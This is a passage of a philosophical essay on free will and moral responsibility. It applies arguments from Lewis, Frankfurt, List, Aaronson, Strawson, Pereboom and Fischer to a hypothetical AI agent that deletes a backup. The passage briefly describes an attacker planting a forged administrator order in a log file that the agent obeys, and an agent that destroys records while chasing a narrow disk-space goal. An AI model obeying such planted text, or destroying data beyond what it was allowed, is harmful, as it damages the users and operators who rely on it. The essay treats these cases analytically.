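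Determinism is compatible with abilities of this kind. The past and the laws of nature fix what the woman chooses, but it can still be true that she would have acted differently if she had chosen differently. The backup agent also meets this condition, since it would have waited if its comparison had favoured waiting.

The main objection is that the agent may have been unable to choose the alternative. Suppose the programmers add a filter that removes "wait" from the list before the agent scores anything. It is still true that if the agent had selected waiting, it would have waited, because the output line works. But the agent can't select an option it never scores. The man with the spider phobia may be in the same position, if his fear leaves him unable to choose to pick the spider up.

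A compatibilist could add that the agent must also have been able to choose otherwise. But if we analyse that ability in the same way, it means that the agent would have chosen otherwise if it had chosen to choose otherwise, and we can then ask whether it could have made that earlier choice. The incompatibilist can also ask, as with the soldered thermostat, why the filter should take away an ability when an ordinary preference doesn't.

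List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* objects that the conditional analysis weakens the idea of freedom. When we deliberate, we believe we really have more than one option open to us, and a claim about what would have happened in a slightly different world seems a poor substitute. This fairly describes how deliberation feels, though a compatibilist can reply that the feeling doesn't show what an ability is.

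### Breaking a law

Lewis answered the consequence argument in his 1981 essay "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". He accepted that if determinism is true and he had raised his hand when in fact he didn't, some law of nature would have been broken, but he insisted that he was able to raise it. In the exchange reproduced in Uzquiano, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, an imagined opponent marvels at this power over the laws of nature and asks whether Lewis can also bend spoons.

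Lewis replied by accepting a weak claim and rejecting a strong one. The weak claim is that he is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken. The strong claim is that he is able to break a law. *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss, 2010) quotes the matching definitions of rendering a proposition false. In the weak sense, it is enough that the proposition would have been false if the person had acted, whatever made it false. In the strong sense, the act itself, or something it caused, must make the proposition false.

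If the backup agent had waited, then on Lewis's picture the world would have been just as it was until shortly before the decision. Then something tiny, perhaps a few electrons in the processor, would have departed from the actual laws, and the comparison would have favoured waiting. The agent would then have waited in the normal way. Sending "wait" breaks no law and doesn't cause the earlier departure. An agent that could send a signal faster than light would be different, because its own act would break a law.

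The consequence argument then fails in both senses. In the weak sense, the sixth premise is false, because the agent could have done something such that L would have been false. In the strong sense, the sixth premise is true but the fifth is false. By waiting, the agent would have falsified the conjunction of P₀ and L, which entails that it deletes, but it would not have falsified L, because the departure from L would have come earlier and from elsewhere. Oddly, the agent therefore has a causal power over the past and the laws taken together, but not over either alone.

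As Pruss points out, Lewis has to deny the natural principle that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. There is some independent reason to doubt it. Suppose a man takes his umbrella only when the radio forecasts rain. Today the forecast was for sun, so he left it at home. He could have taken it, and if he had, the radio would presumably have forecast rain, but he couldn't have made the radio forecast rain.

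The main objection concerns whether the weak ability can be kept separate from the strong one. Van Inwagen replied to Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world would require the ability to perform miracles. *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* (Beebee 2018) defends Lewis against that charge, but argues that his view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we can perform miracles. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities in the best overall summary of everything that happens. Since they describe events rather than force them, it isn't obvious why an agent should lack the power to do something that would make the summary false. Beebee thinks Lewis needs a broadly conditional account of ability to solve this problem. Such an account gives the right results here, since I would raise my hand if I chose to but would not outrun light however hard I tried, though it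 also brings back the case of the agent with the filter.

Lewis's later outline offers a promising way to deal with the filter. In it, someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is a "robust preventer", something that would cause her not to do it and would still be there if things were slightly different. The filter is robust because it would remove "wait" whether the disk was full or nearly full. A severe phobia is robust too. The agent's preference for deleting may not be robust. If one more line in the log, recording that this was the only copy, would have reversed the scores, then a small change in the circumstances would have removed what prevented the agent from waiting.

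This explains why a filter differs from a preference better than the bare conditional analysis does. But it is vague, because it does not specify how small a change has to be, and an agent that would delete the backup on almost any evidence might count as unable to wait. An incompatibilist will object that the log did not contain that line and that the agent had no control over whether it did. She will ask why the agent should be credited with an ability because of what it would have done in circumstances it could not bring about.

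### Blame without alternatives

In 1975, van Inwagen wrote that almost all philosophers thought we must believe an agent could have refrained from an act before we hold the agent responsible for it. Harry Frankfurt had attacked that assumption in 1969 in "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility". If Frankfurt was right, a compatibilist can accept the whole consequence argument and still say that a determined agent may be responsible.

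Frankfurt imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the act, he will make sure that Jones decides on it and does it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to perform the act for his own reasons, and Black never does anything. Jones couldn't have avoided the act, since Black would have made him do it. Yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black hadn't been there.

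A software version is easy to build. A supervising program reads the agent's scores before the agent acts, and if "wait" scores higher than "delete", it swaps the two scores. On the night in question, "delete" scores higher, so the supervisor leaves the scores alone. The agent would have deleted the backup either way, but its own comparison explains why it did so, and the supervisor plays no part in that explanation.

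The usual objection is a dilemma about how Black knows when to step in. If he relies on an earlier sign that settles what Jones will decide, then something had already determined Jones's decision, and the incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't settle it, Jones could still have decided against the act, so he had an alternative. The first case applies to the software version, because the scores settle what the agent will do, so that version will convince only people who already think a determined agent could be responsible.

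Even so, Frankfurt's case changed what the two sides argue about. It makes it plausible that we blame people because of how their acts came about, and that being unable to do otherwise doesn't by itself excuse them. Many incompatibilists accept this and instead argue that determinism rules out sourcehood, which is an agent's being the true source of its acts. They often use cases in which someone has manipulated the agent into having the goals it acts on.

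In 1984, Daniel Dennett drew a similar lesson from the case of Martin Luther. When asked to take back his criticism of the Church, Luther reportedly answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took him more or less at his word. Luther's conscience made recanting impossible, and we still treat his stand as his own free act, for which he deserves credit.

List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. On this reading, he had two options, strongly endorsed one and rejected the other. This is the more natural reading, since someone who says "I can't lie to her" doesn't usually mean that she is physically unable to. If Luther had tried to read out a recantation and found that he physically couldn't, we would understand his words differently and perhaps admire him less. Luther's case therefore supports Dennett's claim less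 strongly than Jones's does, because Frankfurt stipulates that Jones has no alternative.

### Possibility at the level of the agent

List wants to keep the requirement of alternatives without defining them conditionally. He proposes that a system can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under another, and that the description that matters for free will is the one in terms of beliefs, goals and options.

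A small model shows how this is possible. Suppose the backup agent's computer has just four microstates, each a complete specification of every bit. Microstate 1 always leads to microstate 3, and microstate 2 always leads to microstate 4. Microstates 1 and 2 are the same condition when the system is described as an agent, "disk full, undecided". The agent waits in microstate 3 and deletes in microstate 4.

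| State before the decision | Next microstate | What can happen, given that state |
|---|---|---|
| Microstate 1 | 3 | It waits |
| Microstate 2 | 4 | It deletes |
| "Disk full, undecided" (1 or 2) | 3 or 4 | It waits or it deletes |

Each lower-level state has only one possible successor. Microstate 2, for example, can only be followed by deleting. The state "disk full, undecided" has two possible successors because it includes both microstates. List makes the same point with a larger model covering six moments in time. Moving from a finer description to a coarser one doesn't always preserve determinism, and the mathematics of this is not in dispute. It doesn't always preserve indeterminism either, so a process that is random in its details can be deterministic at the coarser level.

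His critics object that the second possibility reflects only our ignorance. The machine was in microstate 2, so it was going to delete, and the description "disk full, undecided" allows two outcomes only because it omits the detail that determines which one occurs. Dice and the weather would have alternatives in this sense too. A die in a shaken cup can land on any of six faces if our description leaves out exactly how it is moving.

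List replies that the objection only repeats what he has already granted, that the system is deterministic at the lower level. Whether it is deterministic at the higher level depends on what follows from its higher-level states, and by that definition it isn't. He also denies that we can assume there is a lowest level that settles the question for all the others. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternating between determinism and indeterminism, is at least coherent. In such a world, asking whether things are deterministic would make sense only if we said at which level.

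List's more important argument is about explanation. Suppose a passenger asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another to take him to King's Cross, and both do. It would be almost impossible to say what the two journeys have in common by describing nerve cells and car parts, but it is easy if we say that each driver understood the request and meant to carry it out. List holds that we should take as real whatever our best explanations require, and that our best explanations of people treat them as choosing among options. A critic could reply that these explanations require only that people imagine they have options. List answers that decision theorists already distinguish the options available to someone from the smaller set she considers, which would make little sense if all options were imaginary.

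List can say that dice have no goals or beliefs, and that alternatives are only one of his three conditions for free will. That rules out free will in dice, but it doesn't explain why two outcomes that are merely compatible with a coarse description of an agent should both be within its power, when six outcomes compatible with a coarse description of a die are not within the die's power. List answers that the human sciences use a special notion of possibility, the availability of options, which differs from chance. The four-state model doesn't capture that difference, since we could relabel its states to describe a die.

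The objection is stronger for software. Nobody can record the complete state of a taxi driver's brain and replay his decision, so a description in terms of his beliefs and goals is the best we have. But the company can log every bit of the backup agent's memory, including the detail that "disk full, undecided" leaves out. An engineer can then load microstate 2 from the log and replay the decision a thousand times, and the agent will delete the backup every time.

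List could reply that someone might replay a decision from a log of billions of operations and still be unable to explain why the agent preferred that act. He ascribes free will to an artificial system only where treating it as a choosing agent clearly explains it better than the alternatives, for example because it is so complex that a non-intentional explanation isn't feasible in practice. This is a reasonable rule for choosing explanations, but it makes whether the agent could have done otherwise depend partly on how good our tools are. If engineers later found a short mechanical explanation of a system, they would have reason to stop ascribing free will to it. List accepts that such conclusions are always provisional, as they are elsewhere in science.

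List also concedes that free will in his sense is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency. If the best psychological theory of humans turned out to be deterministic, humans would lack free will. A description of the backup agent that includes its two scores and its rule of taking the higher one is already in terms of preferences, and it leaves only one outcome open. Two outcomes are open only if we describe the agent before it has formed its preferences. So even if we accept List's account of levels, a program with fixed preferences and a strict rule for acting on them is a poor candidate for free will.

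### Whether chance would help

Making an agent's decisions random might give it alternatives, but the luck objection is that the agent would lose as much as it gained. If a person's entire state of mind up to the moment of choice is compatible with her doing either A or B, nothing about her explains why she did A. In a sentence that List quotes, the philosopher Robert Kane, himself a libertarian, stated the worry that an undetermined action "would be a matter of chance or luck".

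When the agent samples at a temperature of 1, it deletes the backup in about 57% of draws. Two runs from the same state but with different random seeds can therefore end differently, with one deleting the backup and the other waiting. The agent has the same information, goals and scores in both runs, and only the number from the random number generator differs. It would be strange to blame the first run and praise the second because of that number.

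Raising the temperature gives the agent less control over its choice. At 10, it deletes in about 51% of draws, so its two options are almost equally open and its judgement has almost no influence on which one it takes. At 0.1, its judgement has much more influence, but the other option is almost never drawn. Replacing the pseudo-random generator with a radioactive source would give the agent no more control over the draws.

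Some libertarians reply that chance can be part of the process of deciding without being something that happens to the decider. List replies that a choice of A isn't luck if the agent endorses A and chooses on that basis, B was also possible, and the agent's intention makes the difference to what it does. The last condition means that the agent performs the act in the most similar situations where it has the intention, and doesn't perform it in the most similar ones where it lacks the intention.

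The sampled agent does badly by this standard. If we count its higher score for deleting as its intention to delete, then at a temperature of 1 it fails to carry out that intention in more than four runs out of ten. We could say instead that it forms the intention only once the random draw is made. Then the intention controls the act, but the draw determines which intention the agent has, so the act still depends on luck. List's reply works best for someone whose reasons clearly favour one option and who reliably acts on them, and randomness contributes least to choices of that kind.

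### Copying and prediction

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, agrees that ordinary randomness has nothing to do with freedom. A radioactive atom is unpredictable, but physicists can state the exact probability that it will decay in the next hour, and nobody calls it free. He proposes that freedom needs a stronger kind of unpredictability, which he calls Knightian, where no outsider could work out even the probabilities. He finds it hard to see why we would ascribe free will to anything without it, but he doesn't claim that it would be enough for free will.

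A system counts as predictable if some technology allowed by the laws of physics, whether or not anyone has built it, could learn enough about the system, without destroying it, to calculate accurate probabilities for everything it might do. Partial predictability matters little. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed whether a person would next press G or H on a keyboard. It was regularly right about 70% of the time, but few people would feel less free on learning this. Aaronson thinks free will is compatible with a universe run by impersonal laws, but not with the actual existence of a machine that put its forecasts of a woman's every decision in sealed envelopes, for her to open afterwards and find correct.

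A copyable program fails his test because anyone with the backup agent's code, memory and inputs can run a copy and see what it will do. If the agent samples its actions using a radioactive source, the copy still gives the exact probability of each action.

Aaronson imagines an artificial intelligence connected to a gerbil. Sensors track the gerbil's unpredictable movements, and the program uses them to break ties between equally good options. It would be absurd if the gerbil made the program free. Aaronson argues that the gerbil is a detachable part, since engineers could replace it with a different gerbil or an ordinary random number generator and still have the same program. The same is true of the component that draws tokens in a language model.

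Brains may be less predictable than computers. Quantum mechanics forbids any device that makes perfect copies of unknown quantum states. If a person's decisions sometimes depend on quantum-scale details, and if no one could separate those details from the rest of her thinking, then nobody could copy her well enough to predict her. Aaronson says that whether brains are like this is an open scientific question, and that his proposal would be refuted if they turned out to be as predictable as computers with random number generators.

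Aaronson also uses the idea to answer the consequence argument. He divides facts about the past into macrofacts, which an outside device could have recorded without disturbing anything, and microfacts, which it could not. Whether a dinosaur kicked a certain stone is a macrofact, and nobody can change it now. But many different sets of microfacts fit the same macrofacts, and he speculates that our present choices might help select which set was real. Even if he is right, this wouldn't help the backup agent, because an engineer can read every bit of a computer's memory without changing it.

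If random draws give an agent no control over what it does, it isn't clear why the draws with unknown probabilities in Aaronson's proposal should give it any. He can reply that he is describing a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, but then the case for that condition rests mainly on our discomfort at the idea of being predicted or copied. Some of that discomfort is about identity. Aaronson imagines a climber who makes a backup of herself before a dangerous trip, comes home safely and finds the spare copy a nuisance. He asks whether deleting it would be murder, suicide or neither. That question would be hard even if everyone agreed that the climber chose freely to go.

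List thinks predictability doesn't threaten free will. He dislikes alcohol, so he orders a soft drink whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict his order because they understand his reason for it, but the choice is still his.

Aaronson could reply that friends who know someone's tastes are very different from a machine that has captured everything about him. But the way a copy predicts strengthens List's side. To predict what the backup agent will do, the copy has to list the same options, work out the same consequences and compare the same scores. It doesn't bypass the agent's reasons for deleting the backup, and if the original makes a choice by going through those steps, so does the copy. A company that ran the copy the evening before would know that the agent was going to delete the backup, and it could still change the agent's instructions or put a person in charge of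 the disk overnight.

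## Whether an agent with given goals is the source of its acts

The backup agent compared two options and took the one it rated higher, but its programmers supplied the standards behind the ratings. Many incompatibilists think this is the deeper problem with calling such an agent free, and that more open options would not solve it. If its goals came entirely from other people, the deletion seems to have come from those people too. Compatibilists reply that nobody starts out by choosing her own goals, and that an agent can still make given goals its own.

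### The Basic Argument

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives this worry its most general form. He calls it the Basic Argument. With some of its ten steps run together, it goes like this:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
2. To be truly responsible for the act, she must therefore be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some crucial respects.
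3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could make such a choice only by using preferences and values she already had. Call these P1.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must be truly responsible for P1, so she must have chosen P1 as well.
6. She could choose P1 only by using earlier principles, P2, which she must also have chosen, and so on without end.
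7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

None of these steps depends on determinism, and chance wouldn't make people responsible for their characters, since nobody is responsible for a random change in her own character. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. A selfish man may work at becoming generous, but his wish to change and his success depend on what he was already like, which goes back to heredity and early experience.

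Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that would make it at least make sense to say that someone could justly suffer eternal torment in hell for what she did. The backup agent plainly lacks it, because the regress reaches its programmers almost at once. But the regress for a human being also ends outside her, so the argument doesn't justify ranking people above machines.

Strawson reports that the argument convinces almost all the students he has discussed it with, while many professional philosophers dismiss it. Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. We may go easier on a cruel man when we learn how his parents treated him, yet we routinely blame people for acts that express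 characters they never chose. Hartman thinks such mixed intuitions don't adequately support the demand. His reply is persuasive about everyday blame but less so about hell, a punishment so extreme that demanding complete self-creation no longer looks excessive.

### Kane's demand for ultimate responsibility

Robert Kane agrees that origins matter but thinks the regress can end within a person's own life. He defends this view in *Four Views on Free Will*, a debate with Fischer and colleagues. To have what Kane calls ultimate responsibility for an act, an agent must be at least partly responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. Not every free act has to be undetermined. If Luther's character made it impossible for him to recant, he could still be ultimately responsible for refusing, provided that his own earlier choices helped form that character and that nothing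 had settled those choices in advance.

Kane calls such choices self-forming actions. In his example, a woman hurrying to an important business meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that the conflict stirs up indeterminacy in her brain while she is, in effect, trying to do both. Whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. He compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table in anger. Even if chance determines whether the glass breaks, the man is responsible if it does.

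The comparison shows that chance in carrying out an aim doesn't excuse the person who has the aim. But the angry man had only one aim and the woman had two, so it remains unclear what makes her responsible for acting on one rather than the other.

Training a language model by reinforcement learning is superficially similar. The model produces many answers by random draws, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Early draws therefore help to form the model's later character. Kane would not count pseudo-random draws, because the seed determines them. Even if the draws came from radioactive decay, the developers' choice of reward would largely determine which ones had a lasting effect.

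### Designers in thought experiments and in fact

A compatibilist may simply see no harm in goals that come from outside. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, which he first published in 1995, tries to change her mind by making the outside source another agent. In each case, Professor Plum kills a woman called Ms. White for his own advantage:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he considers what to do, they make his reasoning more selfish, and this leads him to decide on the murder.
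2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this later leads him to the same decision.
3. Nobody programmed Plum, but the strict training practices of his community made him reason this way before he was old enough to resist them.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. His genes and surroundings made him reason this way.

Nobody threatens Plum in any of these cases, and he has no irresistible urge to kill. Pereboom builds each case so that Plum's decision meets the conditions set by the main compatibilist theories, as a walk-through on the website of the think tank IEET explains. Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks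 the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

Pereboom is a free-will sceptic, not a libertarian. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he allows that we might have the required control if we, as agents, caused our decisions directly, but he cannot reconcile this with our best physical theories.

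Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one intervention. A goddess called Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and knows everything about it, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. As Diana has calculated, it grows into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who decides after careful deliberation to do the very thing that brings the event about. The argument is short:

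1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and any normal zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Mele presents this as a challenge to compatibilists without endorsing its conclusion. Mickelson argues that the original version is invalid, because even if both premises are true, determinism may not be the reason Ernie isn't free. She suggests that he isn't free because he did not create himself. Ordinary people didn't create themselves either, whether or not determinism is true, so on this reading Mele's story supports Strawson's view rather than hard determinism.

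Diana and the neuroscientists are invented, but AI systems have real designers who try to determine their character. The AI company Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have, and uses it in training them. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom Gudmunsen (2023) quotes in *Artificial Moral Agency*, conclude that robots could not be morally responsible even if engineers gave them every capacity a moral agent needs, because the engineering itself is too much like manipulation.

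This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument from manipulation to determinism. If Ernie lacks responsibility because of his designer's intention, the same reason applies to AI systems but not to people whose parents had no such plan, and Mele's second premise is false. If the intention makes no difference, being designed does not make an AI system less responsible than a human being in a deterministic world. Someone who wants to excuse all machines and blame some people therefore has to reject the step from the designed agent to the ordinary one.

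Real designers also know far less than Diana. Anthropic's constitution warns that training may unintentionally leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and that the model may not be aware of them. If a model ends up with a flawed goal in this way, its designers didn't choose that goal.

### How a given goal could become an agent's own

Suppose the backup agent is built around a language model and now prioritizes freeing disk space over almost everything else. Its developers may have trained it to do this. The operator, the company that runs the servers, may have written the goal into the agent's instructions. Or an attacker may have planted a line in a log file that looked like an administrator's order, and the agent read the line and followed it.

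Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" explains ownership by the structure of an agent's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that craving not to move him, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a will he doesn't want. A willing addict is glad of the same craving, and Frankfurt holds that he may be responsible for taking the drug. Frankfurt calls a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it a "wanton".

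The original backup agent is a wanton, since it rates actions but has no attitude to its own ratings. A language model can at least produce statements about its values. According to *Claude's Constitution*, an unofficial summary of material from an Anthropic system card, Anthropic showed four models the whole constitution and asked each 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Claude Mythos Preview opened every answer with "yes" and also raised the problem each time that the document had presumably shaped the values it was using to judge the document. Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly endorsed the constitution in only 16% of its answers.

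Frankfurt would not be troubled by the circularity, because he thinks it doesn't matter how an agent came to have its desires. But the neuroscientists could give Plum both the selfishness and a second-order desire to be selfish, and then his endorsement would do little to show that he is the source of his acts. The experiment also shows only what the models write when asked, which may not match what drives their behaviour in other settings.

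On Frankfurt's view, the agent owns its trained goal if it endorses acting on it. It can own an operator's instruction indirectly, by endorsing a general policy of following that operator. The attacker's line is more like the unwilling addict's craving if the agent is committed to ignoring such orders. Anthropic tries to build in this kind of commitment. Claude's constitution says that if Claude ever becomes convinced it should help someone gain outsized power, it should take this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it. But a more thorough attack might change what the agent endorses, and Frankfurt would then have to count the attacker's goal as the agent's own.

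John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza avoid this result by adding a condition about history. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they hold that an agent is responsible only if its act comes from a mechanism that is moderately reasons-responsive and is the agent's own. A moderately reasons-responsive mechanism recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and in at least one possible situation it would lead the agent to act differently because there was sufficient reason to. The agent makes the mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it, which involves coming to see itself, on suitable evidence, as having effects in the world and as a fair target of praise and blame.

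Engineers could test for reasons-responsiveness by adding a line to the log saying that the oldest backup is the only copy of a customer's records and seeing whether the agent now waits. An agent with a trained goal or an operator's instruction might pass many tests like this. But if it obeys any official-looking line in a log whatever the consequences, it isn't responsive to reasons when it acts on the attacker's text, even if it reasons well otherwise.

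The history condition is harder to apply. If developers simply trained a model to describe itself as a fair target of blame, its self-description wouldn't rest on evidence in the right way. But parents also teach children to think of themselves as responsible before the children can judge the evidence for it.

Fischer doesn't think that having a designer is enough to stop an agent from being responsible for its acts. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he considers an ordinary couple who conceive Ernie intending him to do a specific thing thirty years later. He finds their intention irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he favours a positive condition on an agent's history, which requires the right kind of process to have taken place, over a negative one, which requires only the absence of manipulation.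 A model that had all its capacities from the moment its training ended might fail a positive condition even if nobody had manipulated it.

Gudmunsen proposes a different test of history, based on work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. An action's causal source is the earlier factor whose connection with the action is most stable when other circumstances vary. An agent lacks autonomy over its action if the causal source is something another agent did. Diana's plan is the source of Ernie's act, because if circumstances had been different, she would have built a different zygote to get the same result. Ordinary parents do not control their children's actions in this way.

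By this test, developers who retrained a model until it reliably freed disk space would be the source of the deletion. They need not have intended to undermine its autonomy, so a careless choice of reward that produced the same flaw in run after run would also count. A quirk that came from the random starting weights and disappeared in the next run would not count against the model's autonomy. It seems odd that a model should be more answerable for a fluke than for something it learned thoroughly. Gudmunsen accepts that random design could leave autonomy intact, but he thinks letting artificial agents evolve is a more achievable way to preserve it.

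Another reply applies only when somebody interferes with the decision itself. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that a directly manipulated process isn't an exercise of the agent's intentional agency. If so, Plum in the first case isn't acting intentionally, let alone freely, and we can't learn anything from the case about ordinary determined action. This reply fits the planted log line less well than it fits a case where someone alters a model's internal activity while it runs. An agent that reads a forged order and works out how to carry it out is more like a clerk who is deceived by a forged invoice but still intends to pay it.

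Daniel Dennett rejects the search for an absolute origin. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he compares the regress with a mock proof that there are no mammals. In the proof, every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so a single mammal would need an endless line of mammal ancestors, which there hasn't been time for. The mistake is to demand a sharp beginning to a gradual change. Dennett thinks responsibility also develops gradually, in a child who has none at first. A defender of the Basic Argument can answer that biology never required every mammal's mother to be a mammal, whereas the second step is a claim about what true responsibility requires. The comparison shows how responsibility could arise if that step is false, but not that it is false.

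Dennett also distinguishes causing from controlling. A controller has aims, watches what happens and makes corrections. The distant past does none of this, so it doesn't control anyone, even if it determines everything. The neuroscientists in Plum's first case do control him. By this standard, developers who release a model and lose all contact with it no longer control it, while those who monitor and retrain it still have some control. An operator who approves each command has more control over the backup agent than one who leaves it alone overnight. An attacker who watches the results and adjusts the planted text also has some control.

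Defenders of the hard-line reply accept that Pereboom's four cases have no relevant differences, but they reason from the fourth case back to the first. It isn't obvious that the ordinary Plum of the fourth case lacks responsibility, and a compatibilist has reasons to think he is responsible. So it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility in the first case either. Some defenders add that a manipulated character in a well-told story can seem responsible, because readers identify with her and attend to her options and reasons.

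If the hard-line reply is right, the origin of a goal never matters in itself. Trained, instructed and thoroughly subverted agents could all be responsible, provided they could reason and control themselves well enough afterwards. The attacker would still be to blame, since two agents can both be responsible for one act. The reply is hardest to accept when a brief manipulation changes what the agent does, as when Plum would have spared White if the neuroscientists had left him alone.

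### Training and upbringing

Plum's third case, in which a community's training forms his character, lies between programming and an ordinary childhood. AI training can sound much like upbringing, and an article in Lawfare describes Anthropic as trying to build a person. In both training and upbringing, someone shapes an agent before it can consent or resist.

Developers have more control over what a model becomes than parents have over what a child becomes. Parents can't pick a child's temperament or rerun her childhood, and friends, teachers and accidents shape her too. Siblings from the same home often turn out very differently. Developers can test a model, return to an earlier copy and try again until it behaves as they want. Their control is still limited, because they write very little of the text a language model first learns from.

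Gudmunsen counts an agent as designed only if somebody gives it a function that explains a good part of what it does. Developers who train a model to be a useful assistant design it in this sense, but parents who hope their daughter will become a doctor don't design her. He thinks dogs, which people shaped by selective breeding, may be a borderline case.

These differences are large, but they look like differences of degree. Parents with Diana's knowledge would control their child more completely than any company controls its models. A model that learned from its own experience for twenty years without correction would have a history much more like a person's. A training process could therefore deprive a model of responsibility that an ordinary upbringing leaves intact, but only because it fixes the result more tightly, not because it is called "training".

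### Whether revising goals requires feeling

Growing up usually includes questioning some of what one was taught. Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran make that power essential to free will in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that List's three conditions are necessary but describe only functional autonomy. They distinguish three levels:

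- At Level 1, functional autonomy, a system pursues fixed ends flexibly without human intervention in real time.
- At Level 2, strong free will, it can also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values. The Sharif philosophers hold that this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.
- At Level 3, moral responsibility, it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

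They place self-driving cars and even the most advanced language models at Level 1, partly to stop developers from escaping blame by saying that the system decided.

Some of their disagreement with List is about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about responsibility rather than free will, and warns against conflating the two questions. List thinks free will may be necessary for responsibility but isn't sufficient, so he could accept a separate Level 3. The Sharif philosophers also object that he gives higher-level states such as values no real causal role. That seems unfair, because his condition of causal control already requires that the agent's intention make a difference to what the agent does.

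Their more interesting claim is that a system can't revise its ultimate goals unless it has feelings. They reason that an agent must care about its values to revise a goal in light of them, and that caring requires experiences in which things matter to it. Yet a program can do something very like this with no obvious need for experience. Suppose the backup agent's main goal is to keep the disk less than 80% full, and it also aims to protect customers' records. It reviews a year of its decisions, finds that the first goal has often led it to destroy records, and replaces that goal with a weaker one.

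The Sharif philosophers could reply that the agent never revised its ultimate goal, which was always to protect records. But a woman who gives up her career to look after her father because she values her family more may not have revised her ultimate goal either. If she later reconsiders that value, she will have to rely on another. If free will required her to revise all her values, she would face Strawson's regress, and feelings would not help her complete it.

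Feelings also originate outside the agent, since evolution and upbringing gave human beings their capacity for guilt. Pereboom could add guilt and pride to Plum's story without making Plum look any more like the true source of the murder. So Level 2 does not meet Kane's demand for an ultimate source, although the Sharif philosophers say it does.

Feeling may still help people change their goals. Guilt keeps a person's attention on what she has done and makes it unpleasant to carry on as before. A signal that nobody feels might do the same in a machine by interrupting its plans and starting a review of its goals. A serious objection is that nothing is truly a value for an agent unless things can go well or badly for it. But anyone who holds this has to explain why an agent without feeling can pursue a goal but can't assess one.

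The Sharif philosophers also appeal to experiments by Nahmias and colleagues, in which people were more willing to ascribe free will to a robot if they believed it could feel emotions like guilt. These results show how people apply the concept of free will, but not whether an agent must have feelings to revise its goals. Gudmunsen argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, because we can judge whether non-human agents are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. His argument is suggestive but not decisive, since moral agency could have conditions that are very hard to check.

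The emotions the Sharif philosophers name are more clearly connected with blame. The philosophers call them "Strawsonian" after Peter Strawson, Galen's father, who in 1962 tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. A wrongdoer that cannot feel guilt cannot take blame to heart, however well it understands the charge. That would be a reason to require feeling at Level 3 rather than Level 2. The backup agent that rewrote its own goal might then be able to correct itself without being an appropriate target of resentment.

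## Tests for free will applied to today's AI systems

Nobody can tell by watching a machine whether it is the true source of its goals. List thinks we don't need to know. Courts hold people responsible without asking whether they controlled everything that shaped their characters, and he would judge machines by the same ordinary standard. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

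1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The first condition uses deliberately minimal definitions of belief and desire. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. The backup agent's record that the disk is full could count as a belief, and its two scores as a desire.

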